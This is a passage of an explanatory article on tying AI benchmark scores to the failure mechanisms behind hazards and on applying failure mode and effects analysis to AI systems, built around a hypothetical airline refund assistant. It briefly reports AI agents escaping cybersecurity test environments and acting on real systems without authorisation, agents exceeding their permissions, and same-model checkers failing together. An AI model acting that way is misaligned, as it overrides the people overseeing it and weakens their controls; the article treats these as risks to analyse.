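# Linking AI benchmarks to the failure mechanisms behind hazards

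## Hazards, failure mechanisms and benchmark scores

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Developers run a system on the items and report a score, usually the share of correct answers, so that anyone can compare systems. Researchers have long used benchmarks to track progress, and regulators now use them too. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model by its systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*).

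Safety engineers start with an injury or loss that could occur, then work back to the conditions that would allow it and the processes that could bring those conditions about. A benchmark score helps them much more if it tracks one of those processes than if it tracks something merely correlated with the harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, argues similarly that for risk estimates in general, analysts should go beyond isolated measures of what a model can do, map the causal pathways that end in harm, and estimate how likely and how severe each one is.

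### A refund assistant

Suppose an airline runs an assistant on its website. When a customer asks a question, a search component called the retriever looks through the airline's policy documents and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. One customer asks whether she can claim a discounted fare after she has flown. The assistant says yes, although the airline's current policy doesn't allow it. She books a flight because of this answer, and the airline later rejects her claim.

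The airline example is hypothetical but based on a real case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt bought flights after his grandmother died, relying on an Air Canada chatbot's statement that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The policy on the airline's bereavement page did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its procedure and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

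The tribunal did not establish why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada supplied no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) classes the incident as primarily a failure of a technical component, but the tribunal made no such finding. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat would have needed a technical explanation, but Moffatt could win without one because the claim depended on whether the statement was inaccurate and careless, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money.

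### Harm and hazard

Harm is the injury or loss that people or institutions suffer. In the example, the customer pays a fare she would otherwise have avoided, and the airline may lose money and reputation in the resulting dispute.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Leveson and Thomas (2018) distinguish hazards from harm in the *STPA Handbook*, the manual for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback in a whole system. In one of their examples, a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies from it also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. They can do something about the release, so it is useful to name it separately. Leveson and Thomas also warn against listing a component fault as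 a hazard. "Brake failure" and "hydraulic leak" are possible causes of a hazard, and an analyst who starts with them will tend to overlook less obvious causes.

For the refund assistant, the hazard is that a customer relies on a false statement of policy. This definition deliberately includes the customer in the system along with the software, because the airline has some influence over whether people rely on an answer. For example, it can display the policy text beside the answer or pass difficult questions to staff. The hazard does not always lead to harm, since a customer who believes the false statement but never needs a refund loses nothing.

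Writers on AI also use "hazard" in other senses, and the differences affect what a test result means. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons that covers 12 "hazard categories", which are kinds of content such as violent crimes, defamation, privacy and specialised advice on health or money. A chatbot earns a good grade by resisting prompts designed to elicit such content. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead treats a model's capabilities as hazards where possible, because people can use the same capability for good or bad ends. It concedes that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective.

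The term "hazard" has no settled usage, even in safety cases, the structured arguments that developers make for a system being safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, then asks whether a misspecified goal, a well-established hazard in AI, is always a hazard or only in a superintelligent system that is scheming on purpose.

A capability test measures a hazard directly when the capability is itself the hazard, which leaves little to link. But if the hazard is a state of a deployed system that includes customers, documents and staff, a test of the model alone can at best measure something that contributes to that state. From here on, "hazard" means a state of a system, as it does in safety engineering, except where a named source uses it differently.

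### Failure modes, effects and mechanisms

In reliability engineering, a failure mode is the way a part or function fails, as seen from outside. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the examples of a valve that "does not open" and, for software, a timeout that expires too early. The refund assistant's failure mode is stating a rule that is not the airline's policy.

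An effect is what the failure mode brings about. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) separates the local effect on the part itself from the effect one level up and the end effect on the whole system. In the airline case, the local effect is a false sentence in a chat window, and the effect one level up is that the refund desk receives a claim it has to reject. The end effect is that the service has misled a customer, who has acted on a false rule. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) takes its name from these two terms. It lists how each part can fail, why, with what effect, and how anyone would notice.

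A failure mechanism is the process by which a cause produces a failure mode. The 1980 standard deals mainly with hardware and excludes software. It describes the causes of failure as physical or chemical processes, design defects and the like. Electropedia's *failure mechanism* (2015), an entry now marked obsolete, also includes logical processes, so it can cover programs and models. Electropedia's *failure cause* (2024) defines the cause separately, as a set of circumstances that can originate at any stage from specification to maintenance. At the airline, the cause might be that nobody withdrew last year's fare policy when the new one came out. The mechanism is then that the retriever picks the old document, because its wording is closer to the customer's question, and the model repeats the old rule as if it still applied.

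At least two other mechanisms can produce the same sentence on the customer's screen. The retriever may find nothing relevant, and the model may invent a rule like those airlines usually offer. Or the retriever may return the correct, current page and the model may misread it, for instance by applying the deadline for one kind of refund to another.

Each of these calls for a different repair:

- If the retriever returns superseded documents, the airline has to clear out its archive or make the retriever check dates. A better language model would not help, and might report the outdated rule more faithfully than the old one did.
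- If the model invents rules, the airline can require it to quote a passage for every rule that it states, and to hand the customer over to staff when it has no passage to quote. A tidy archive does little here, because the model is not drawing on the archive.
- If the model misreads correct documents, the airline needs a model that reads better, or policies in plainer language. A requirement to quote may achieve little, since a model can quote the right sentence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

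Pan and colleagues describe a case similar to the first. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician acts on it. Checking each part separately might not have revealed a fault, because the retriever found a relevant document, the model summarised it correctly, and the technician followed the instructions.

### One score, several mechanisms

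Suppose now that the airline tests its assistant on 1,000 refund questions and finds 940 correct answers, an accuracy of 94%. A little algebra shows how much this leaves open. Let *s* be the share of questions for which the retriever returns a superseded document, *n* the share for which it returns nothing relevant, and *c* the share for which it returns the current document, so that *s* + *n* + *c* = 1. Let *e*ₛ, *e*ₙ and *e*꜀ be the chances of a wrong answer in each case. Then

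error rate = *s* · *e*ₛ + *n* · *e*ₙ + *c* · *e*꜀ = 0.06

The test supplies only the 0.06, and five quantities on the left remain free even with the constraint on the shares. One assistant might retrieve a superseded document for 6% of questions, repeat the wrong rule every time and make no other mistakes. Another might find nothing for 10% of questions and invent a false rule for 60% of those. A third might always retrieve the current page but misread it 6% of the time. All three score 94%, so an airline that knew only the score would have to guess which repair to pay for.

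The scores would not stay equal for long either. Each time the airline rewrites a fare rule and leaves the old document in place, the first assistant is likely to get worse, while the third may not change. But the benchmark might not show the difference. If its questions and answer key predate the rewrite, outdated answers will still count as correct.

The airline's accuracy test measures an outcome by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. Measuring a mechanism requires checking an intermediate step, for example by recording whether each retrieved document was in force on the day, or whether the rule in an answer appears in any document. A mechanism measure helps identify what to repair, but it covers only the mechanisms someone has listed, whereas an outcome measure can detect wrong answers from any process, including one nobody has thought of.

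Outcome measures also fail to detect when a system reaches the right answer in the wrong way. For example, an assistant that invents refund rules will sometimes guess correctly. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and declines or asks for human review. A plain accuracy score instead gives a point for the lucky guess and none for the refusal.

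### From a component to a harm

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) sets out a chain of concepts that shows how a given measurement relates to harm. The chain begins with a component of the AI system, such as its training data, model or output. Each component has attributes, or observable properties, and a measure assigns a value to one of them. A criterion is the threshold or standard for judging whether that value is within safe bounds. The system is in a hazardous state when an attribute moves out of bounds in a way that could lead to harm. The last step is harm itself, which refers only to what people experience once the system is in use.

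They use lending as an example. The component is the output of a system that decides on loans, and the attribute is how its decisions are distributed across social groups. The measure compares approval rates between the groups, and the criterion is that the rates should be equal. If they are not, the hazard is an unequal distribution of outcomes, and the harm falls on the people refused loans.

The refund assistant can go through the same chain twice, with the measurement at a different place each time. The thresholds here are invented.

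| Link | Measured at the answer | Measured at the retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The assistant's output | The retriever |
| Attribute | Agreement with the policy in force | Whether the retrieved documents are in force |
| Measure | Share of test answers that are correct | Share of test searches that return a superseded document |
| Criterion | At least 99% | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Hazard | A customer relies on a false statement of policy | The same |
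| Harm | The customer pays a fare that she would have avoided | The same |

The chain has no separate link for the failure mechanism, which enters through the choice of component and attribute at the top. The left-hand column contains an outcome measure and the right-hand column a mechanism measure, although both end in the same hazard and harm. The weak point in both columns is the step from criterion to hazard. A retriever that breaches its threshold gives the airline reason to suspect a hazard, but one that meets it does not rule the hazard out, because the model can still invent or misread information. Few people have checked such steps against experience. Among 791 measures, Rismani and colleagues found no component-level measurement that anyone had traced empirically to a harm users suffered.

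### When a proxy is good enough

A construct is the property that a score is meant to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues use the term only for abstract properties that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. They use "criterion" for something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, whereas Rismani and colleagues use it for a safety threshold. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct.

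Their example is a system that solves 15 out of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a modest step to conclude that the system can also handle textbook linear algebra questions, which draw on overlapping techniques, but concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires much more evidence. On this view, validity depends on the claim people make from a score as well as on the test itself, and psychometrics distinguishes several kinds of evidence for it. The airline's 94% may be decent evidence that the assistant can answer questions like those in the test, but it is a poor measure of the construct "faithfulness to current policy" if no policy changed while the test was running.

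A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters. The airline cares how many customers it misleads, but it measures accuracy on test questions because they are easy to mark. When the question is about safety, almost every benchmark score is a proxy, so the practical issue is which decisions it can support.

A benchmark score can often support a ranking of models. An airline choosing between two language models for the same assistant needs to know only which one will mislead fewer customers, so the score can be wrong about how many as long as it puts the models in the right order. Research cited by Salaudeen and colleagues offers some general support for this use. In that research, changes to training methods or model designs that raised scores across several benchmarks also tended to improve performance on new, real-world tasks. However, the ranking must concern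 the mechanism that is causing the trouble. If the airline's retriever keeps returning old policies, a test that gives each model the correct document is of little use, because it ranks the models by how well they read.

It is also reasonable to use benchmark scores to spot regressions, meaning changes that make a system worse. If accuracy on the same 1,000 questions drops from 94% to 88% after an update, something has almost certainly broken, and the airline can hold the update back before it knows the cause. A steady score is weaker evidence that nothing has broken. If an update removes 30 invented rules but adds 30 outdated ones, accuracy stays at 94% while different customers are misled.

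Deciding that the hazard is under control requires much more than knowing which of two systems scores better or whether a score has improved. The airline needs to know that false statements are rare enough in absolute terms, under the conditions that customers will actually create, whichever mechanism might produce them. Ghosh and colleagues are partly inconsistent on this point. They recommend AILuminate for setting baselines and tracking changes, which a proxy can do, and they state that no evaluation system can guarantee safety. Yet they also list informed decisions about "deployment readiness" among the benchmark's uses. A high grade can inform a decision to deploy but is not enough to justify it, partly because version 1.0 tests a single prompt and a single response, and so misses hazards that emerge only over a longer conversation.

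According to Pan and colleagues, a claim of reliability would also need a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. That evidence is no longer valid when the conditions materially change, which includes changes to the documents a system searches. The airline could therefore have to retest the refund assistant whenever someone edits a fare rule.

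## How to run a failure mode and effects analysis on an AI system

Before the airline can measure the mechanisms behind its assistant's mistakes, it needs a list of them and some idea of which matter most. FMEA is an established way to get both. The US armed forces set out the method in 1949 in MIL-P-1629, which the Department of Defense revised in 1980. According to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, the method reached the car industry in the mid-1970s, when Ford began using it to assess safety risks.

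NASA also made FMEA central to its quality work, and several bodies later wrote standards for it (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*). Under the international standard, IEC 60812, an analyst starts with the ways a component can fail and traces the effects up through the system. Under the handbook that American and German car industry associations publish together, the analyst starts with failures of the whole system and works down to the parts. Engineers also distinguish a design FMEA, which examines the parts of a product, from a process FMEA, which examines the steps in making or doing something.

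### The procedure

FMEA is usually a team exercise, because no one person knows every way a system can go wrong. The airline's team would include engineers as well as someone from the refund desk and whoever publishes the fare rules.

The team first defines the system's boundary and conditions of use. It might include the policy archive, the retriever, the language model and the chat window, but leave out the booking system. It would also record who asks the questions, in which languages, and how often fare rules change. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in such a description, so the airline should also consider customers who try to trick the assistant into promising a refund.

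Next, the team lists the function of each part. The wording needs care, because a failure is a departure from a function. For example, a retriever that returns last year's fare policy has failed if its function is "return the policy in force that answers the question", but not if its function is "return a relevant document".

For each function, the team then asks how it could go wrong, what could cause that, and what effect it would have. Younus and colleagues reproduce an example from the car industry handbook about the motor of an electric window. The cause is a bend in the brush card body, which holds the motor's brushes in position. The failure mode is that the commutation system, which carries current between the coils, occasionally connects the wrong coils. The effect is that the motor turns too slowly and with too little force. An engineer who analysed the brush card on its own would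 enter the bend as the failure mode. Similarly, returning a superseded policy is a failure mode of the retriever, but for the assistant as a whole it is part of the mechanism that produces a false statement.

The team also records existing controls. Some, such as a rule that staff must archive old policies, prevent failures, and others, such as a weekly review of conversations, detect them.

Then the team rates each row from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity (*S*) is how bad the effect is, occurrence (*O*) is how often the failure happens, and detection (*D*) is how likely the failure is to escape notice. A high detection rating therefore means that the failure is hard to notice, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. The risk priority number is the product of the three:

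RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

The risk priority number (RPN) runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. It is only a rough guide, since it multiplies ratings that are often matters of judgement.

The ratings mean little without a written definition of each number. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses scales from an American Association of Physicists in Medicine report on radiotherapy. An occurrence rating of 1 means the failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and a 10 means more than 5%. For detection, a 1 means a failure has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of going unnoticed, and a 10 means more than a 1 in 5 chance. The severity scale runs from "no effect" to "catastrophic" and isn't tied to frequencies.

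A team has to resolve disagreements about scores and decide which failure modes to examine further. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure mode independently, and the whole team then discussed the differences until it agreed. The team examined every failure mode with an RPN of 100 or more, a threshold it chose partly to keep the number of cases manageable. This kind of threshold can exclude rare but severe failures, so *fNIRS in global child health research*, an FMEA of a brain-imaging project in Bangladesh, also examined problems with high severity ratings and low RPNs.

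Teams also have to decide whether their ratings should account for existing controls. Mercolli and colleagues leave controls out of the first round of ratings to avoid bias, then include them when they repeat the analysis. The airline example below includes them from the start, which is simpler but underrates a failure if a control works less well than the team believes.

After acting on the worst rows, the team rates them again. The new ratings show whether the action was enough and which failure now ranks highest.

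### The refund assistant's table

This short FMEA for the refund assistant uses invented ratings. In every row, the end effect is that a customer relies on a false rule and pays a fare she would otherwise have avoided.

| Failure mode | Cause | Current control | *S* | *O* | *D* | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever returns a superseded policy | Nobody withdrew the old document | Staff review a sample of conversations | 7 | 5 | 8 | 280 |
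| The model misreads the current policy | One page gives deadlines for two kinds of refund | Staff review a sample of conversations | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| The model invents a rule | The retriever finds nothing relevant | A script flags rules that appear in no document | 7 | 3 | 4 | 84 |

Severity is 7 throughout because the customer loses the same amount of money whichever way the assistant went wrong. Suppose an occurrence score of 3 on the airline's scale means about 1 refund answer in 100, and a 5 means about 1 in 25.

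The detection ratings differ most. An answer based on a superseded policy is hard to spot because it reads well and matches a real airline document. Staff who don't remember when the rule changed will probably let it through. When the model misreads a current policy, a careful reviewer can catch the error by checking the policy page. An invented rule is the easiest to catch, because a script can search the archive and find no such rule.

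The superseded policy has an RPN of 280, more than three times that of an invented rule, so the airline addresses it first. It withdraws the old documents, puts an expiry date on every policy, and sets an alarm that goes off when the retriever returns an expired document. If these changes lower the occurrence score to 2 and the detection score to 3, the new RPN is 7 × 2 × 3 = 42, and misreading, at 126, becomes the most urgent problem.

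Severity stays at 7 because none of these measures reduces the harm to a person who believes a false answer. If the airline promised to honour whatever the assistant told customers, the loss would move from the customer to the airline, and the team would have to rate severity again.

### Which cells a benchmark can fill

A benchmark can help most with occurrence, if someone sorts the errors. The assistant's 94% on the earlier 1,000 questions doesn't fit any row of the table. But if an engineer read the logs of the 60 wrong answers and found that 40 came from superseded policies, 10 from misreadings and 10 from inventions, those counts would correspond to the occurrence ratings of 5, 3 and 3. If some of the 60 fitted none of the rows, the team would know that its list was incomplete.

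The counts are small, so the ratings are less exact than they look. For 10 cases in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. For 40 cases, it is about 2.9% to 5.4%. The ranges don't overlap, so the airline can be fairly confident that superseded policies are the more common problem, at least for questions like those in the test.

A model with a good average score may also fail often on slightly unusual inputs. Mercolli and colleagues trained a model to outline the liver in CT scans. It did well on its test set, scoring 0.857 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. When they changed a scan so slightly that a person would hardly notice, the outline became clearly worse. Someone rating the occurrence of "the model fails on a slightly altered scan" would need a test that alters scans, because the ordinary test score doesn't measure this failure.

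Benchmarks can sometimes inform detection too, but only if the test includes the control. An accuracy test runs the assistant without the people who review its conversations, so it can't show what they would catch. The airline could plant 50 outdated answers among the conversations that staff review. If staff caught 10, the control would be missing 80% of such answers. The airline might rate that as an 8. On the medical scale it would be a 10, the top rating, which covers miss rates of 20% or more.

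The airline can't rate severity from a set of refund questions, because they don't show what a false answer costs the customer who acts on it. To estimate that cost, the airline would look at fare differences, past disputes and decisions such as *Moffatt*. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a 2025 presentation by safety engineers, Paul Schmitt described the same separation of severity from occurrence for machine learning. He said that severity ratings come down from the FMEA of the whole system, while occurrence ratings go up to it from the parts.

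A better benchmark can help the airline only to a limited extent, because two of the three numbers in each row will still depend on facts about customers and staff, however many questions are added.

### Three views of what can fail

An analyst applying FMEA to an AI system has to decide what counts as a part. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) treats the steps of building a model as the parts. Pan and colleagues' AI-FMEA looks at the running system and sorts its failures into four levels. Mercolli and colleagues use the steps of a clinic's work, one of which involves a machine learning model. The table shows a row from each, lightly reworded.

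| | Schmitt and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Mercolli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the failure occurs | Development step: preprocess data | Level 1: technical component | Clinical step: machine learning system |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data processing | Distribution or concept drift | Faulty model prediction |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values | New users, sensors, policies or document collections | Non-robust model |
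| Effect or signal | For the team to fill in | Drift in embeddings; errors on sentinel cases; decline with stable inputs | Faulty output |
| Control | Standardised data cleaning | Drift monitoring; targeted re-evaluation; conservative routing | None assumed in the first round |
| Ratings | For the team to fill in | None | *O* = 3, *S* = 8, *D* = 10; RPN = 240 |

Schmitt and colleagues, from the autonomous-vehicle company Torc and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland, apply process FMEA to machine-learning development. The car industry mostly uses this method in manufacturing. Their development pipeline has eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model. They treat the model as the pipeline's product and reason that if each step is sound, the model should be too.

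The template already has the steps, failure modes, causes and best practices filled in. Guide words such as "missing" (used in the row above), "incorrect" and "too little" help a team think of failures. The team assigns the severity, occurrence and detection ratings itself, which makes sense because the same gap in the data could be harmless in one product and deadly in another.

Analysing the pipeline can lead to a more precise repair. At the Torc event, Krzysztof Pennar, a safety engineer at the company, described analyses of driving systems that end with a recommendation to improve the training data. He said the data might be fine, and the real fault might be that people had systematically mislabelled it. A process FMEA examines labelling as a separate step with its own failure modes.

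There is little evidence that the method works in practice. Schmitt called the paper "really conceptual" at the event and said that Torc had spent several months trying the approach on a model of its own. He and his colleagues also said that the method is not a stand-alone tool and does not replace a formal hazard analysis. If the airline buys its language model from another company, it can't inspect most of the eleven steps. But it controls its own documents, and Schmitt and colleagues list a similar failure at the step where data enters the pipeline: delays can leave a model training on outdated information.

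**The running system.** Pan and colleagues start from the finished system and ask at what level a failure occurs:

- Level 1 covers technical components, including the model, the data pipeline and the retriever. A wrong prediction belongs here, and so does unsupported text.
- Level 2 covers the operational loop of an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions using software tools. Each output may look plausible while the agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check or keeps retrying without limit.
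- Level 3 covers conduct. The agent does something that it had no permission to do, or breaches privacy or human oversight.
- Level 4 covers networks of agents and the way people govern them. Errors can spread from one agent to the next, or all the agents can make the same mistake.

The difference between Levels 2 and 3 is subtle. At Level 2, an analyst asks whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have, and at Level 3, whether someone had authorised its actions. Pan and colleagues illustrate all four levels with incidents in which AI agents broke out of cybersecurity tests. An agent found a route out of the test environment (Level 1), carried on past the intended boundary (Level 2) and affected real systems without authorisation (Level 3), while the people running the test had too little oversight of it (Level 4).

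Many of the 12 failure modes in the AI-FMEA table span more than one level, so the levels are more useful for prompting questions that an analysis of components would miss than for sorting failures into separate categories. The refund assistant's failures are at Level 1 because it only answers questions. If the airline allowed it to pay refunds, an invented rule could lead to a Level 3 failure, because the assistant might pay out money it had no authority to give.

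Level 4 matters for the detection column. Suppose the airline adds a second AI agent to check the first one's answers, and both use the same language model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. The checker could easily misread the same page in the same way, so the airline shouldn't lower its detection rating until it has tested the pair.

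Pan and colleagues list signals that a failure would leave, rather than rating detection. The embeddings in the row above are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent its inputs, and a drift in them suggests that users are asking about new things. Sentinel cases are presumably fixed questions that an operator asks repeatedly to see whether the answers change. The list is useful for choosing measurements because each signal can be measured. But without ratings, a team can't use the table to decide which of the 12 failure modes to tackle first.

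The clinical workflow example is the oldest of the three and the only one with a full set of numbers. Mercolli and colleagues imagine a model that finds lesions in a PET/CT scan and a physician who reads its output before deciding on treatment. They warn that their ratings are illustrative, but their reasoning shows how a team might choose ratings.

They consider three causes of a faulty prediction. A hardware failure is rare and obvious, so its RPN is only 5. An unsuitable input has an RPN of 30, since the output will probably look wrong. The third cause is a model that isn't robust. They set occurrence at only 3 because they assume nobody is deliberately altering the scans. But they set severity at 8 because the model could miss a tumour, and detection at 10 because in the worst case nobody would notice. The resulting RPN of 240 is the highest in their analysis.

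The same fault appears again in the next step of the workflow, where physicians interpret the data and "faulty ML output" is one of the causes. Here it is rated 6 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 2 for detection, which gives an RPN of 120. The severity is higher because the step is closer to the patient, and the detection rating is much lower because trained people are looking at the result.

Mercolli and colleagues draw a fault tree to show how the steps connect. It starts from the outcome they want to avoid, a patient receiving the wrong treatment, and works back through the events that could lead to it. On the branch that involves the model, the patient receives the wrong treatment only if the output is wrong and the physicians fail to notice. Good checks by the physicians would therefore justify a lower detection rating for the model in a second round. If the rating fell from 10 to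 3, for example, the RPN would drop from 240 to 72 without any change to the model.

They consider it unwise to rely on this barrier alone and also want clinics to test the model regularly with their own data, including corrupted and deliberately altered scans. Suppliers should document how they tested for robustness. If that testing covers the failures that could arise in the clinic's workflow, the clinic could lower the occurrence rating and possibly the detection rating. This is one of the clearest accounts of how a test result should enter an FMEA, although the paper doesn't say how good a result must be to lower a rating by one point.

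The clinic's approach is the closest match for the refund assistant. Like the clinic, the airline has bought a model it can't fully inspect, and it can do more about the work around the model than the model itself.

### Language models as drafters

An FMEA takes a lot of expert time, so several groups have asked whether language models could do some of the work. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tried this on the Radiation Planning Assistant, an automated system developed at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. It outlines organs and tumours on CT scans and drafts radiotherapy plans. Experts had already analysed the system twice, and the later analysis listed 290 possible failure modes.

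The researchers wanted to know whether language models could find failure modes the experts had missed. Physicists, quality engineers and software developers each questioned a model of their choice. They used four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team threw out 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones. It then rated these by consensus without consulting the models' ratings.

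Only 3 of the 79 exceeded the RPN threshold of 125 that an earlier study had used. All three concerned people's responsibilities. In the highest-scoring one, at 8 × 5 × 9 = 360, a user skips the quality check because the software seems to have done it already. In another, staff assume that a colleague is responsible for validation, and in the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but said their own procedures made them unlikely.

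The models were much worse at rating. Their average ratings for the 79 failure modes compare with the experts' as follows:

| Average rating | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

Part of the gap may exist because the team kept the higher RPN when two models proposed the same failure mode with different RPNs, which raised the models' average. Even so, a hospital that relied on the models' ratings would probably spend much of its time on minor problems. The experts' ratings are also estimates, but the experts knew which checks the clinics already had, which may be why they thought failures were easier to notice.

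The study doesn't show how complete a list the models could write alone, because the team removed everything that the earlier analyses had found and never counted how many of the experts' failure modes the models missed. Each participant also used different prompts and settings, so another group might not get the same 79.

Kabakci-Zorlu, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *From Documents to Database*, tested completeness, though on industrial equipment. They asked a small IBM language model to list the places where 12 types of equipment, such as a hammer drill, can fail, and compared its lists with lists written by experts. They measured precision, the share of the model's entries that matched the experts' list, and recall, the share of the experts' list that the model found.

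| What the model received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Three passages from a guide | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Five passages | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| The whole guide | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues wrote the guides for the experiment and put the failure locations in them, so the impressive improvement came mostly from the model extracting answers it had been given. With no documents, it found about one in nine. Larger and newer models may well do better from memory, but the airline's situation is closer to the test without documents, because nobody has written a manual listing the ways its assistant can fail.

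Models' drafts can also look more authoritative than they are. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared documents that language models and human experts wrote for systems engineering, a field with similar paperwork. The models' documents closely resembled the experts' on an automatic measure of text similarity, but a manual comparison showed that the models settled on requirements too early, specified too much detail and gave unsupported estimates. Such estimates would be particularly hard to spot in an FMEA, where each rating is a single number in a cell.

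The airline could reasonably ask several models for failure modes and have its own team strike out the bad ones, as Nair and colleagues did. The team should do this before the airline asks for causes and controls. Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues found it crucial for an expert to intervene between stages, because a wrong entry early in an FMEA makes everything that follows from it wrong too.

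## Where FMEA transfers to AI systems and where it does not

Much of an AI product is ordinary engineering around a model, and FMEA works for that part much as it does for a pump or a valve. A team can write down the functions of retrieval, tool interfaces, permissions and human review, and failures in them usually leave a trace. Suppose the airline's assistant pays refunds through a payment tool, whose function is to pay the approved amount once. If the tool times out after sending the money, the assistant may try again and pay twice. The payment log would show both transfers, and a rule rejecting repeated claim numbers would block the second.

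Pan and colleagues list similar faults in their AI-FMEA. A tool can fail because its supplier changes the interface, and the signs are a spike in tool errors and agents taking more steps to finish a task. An agent can act on the wrong target because it has more permissions than it needs, and one sign is an attempt to use credentials. They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like an untrusted service account's. For the airline, this would mean writing a refund procedure and blocking payments above a limit with a separate program that the assistant can't switch off.

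FMEA also fits human review, although people's lapses are harder to count. The function might be "staff read the policy before approving a refund above $200", and the failure mode is that they approve the refund without reading the policy. Pan and colleagues include automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the conditions that affect whether anyone catches a technical failure.

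FMEA fits other parts of an AI system less well. It works best when parts have separate functions, failure rates are fairly stable, failures are independent and unintentional, someone can notice a failure, and harm begins with a faulty part. Each of these assumptions can be false for an AI system, though some are easier to repair than others.

### Functions inside a neural network

For most of a large language model, nobody can isolate a part and explain what it is for, as an engineer can with the brush card in a window motor. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute this difficulty to developers fitting a huge number of values to data through optimisation, instead of assembling parts that someone designed and can interpret one by one.

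Practitioners run into the same problem. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed people who assess machine learning systems. One research scientist told them that a system's functions are often "embedded in some distributed representation", so the boundaries an analyst would look for aren't there.

A specification for the refund assistant can list "read the policy", "check the date" and "decline when unsure" as separate functions, but many of the same model parameters probably contribute to all three, so repairing one can disrupt the others. If the airline trains the model to decline more often, the model may start declining questions it used to answer correctly.

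A team can get around this by treating the model as a single part, as Mercolli and colleagues did in the clinic, or by analysing the steps of building it, as Schmitt and colleagues did. Some interviewees suggested dividing a product by its uses, such as logging food and informing users in a diet app. These are reasonable ways to keep an FMEA going, but a row such as "faulty output, because the model is not robust" shows the team what to guard against and very little about how to repair it. An FMEA can prompt experiments, but the team still needs to run them to find the mechanism inside the model.

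### Failure rates that change

A manufacturer can run thousands of identical valves until they break, and the resulting failure rate should be a good guide to the next batch. An AI system can change under the same name when its supplier updates the model, an engineer rewrites the prompt or someone adds documents to the archive, so an occurrence rating based on the earlier version may no longer apply.

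California's records of self-driving car tests show how much a rate can change over time. Companies report every disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues fitted trends to the reports from December 2017 to November 2019, adjusting for miles driven. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Waymo's and Zoox's showed no clear trend. A rate that falls by 7% a month more than halves within a year, so a single occurrence rating for Cruise over the whole period would have been too low at the start and too high at the end. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.

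Reliability engineers already have methods for failure rates that change over time. Pan and colleagues treat each retraining or policy change as a repair and compare the failure rate before and after it. The comparison needs a denominator, such as miles, hours of work or tool calls. Ten false refund answers are a failure rate of 2% if the assistant answered 500 questions, but 0.02% if it answered 50,000.

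FMEA can therefore cope with change if the team treats occurrence as a dated measurement. The airline would record the model version, prompt and document set that produced each rating, and discard the rating when any of them changed materially. This is more work than most hardware teams face, and it fails if a supplier changes the model without telling its customers.

### Checkers that fail together

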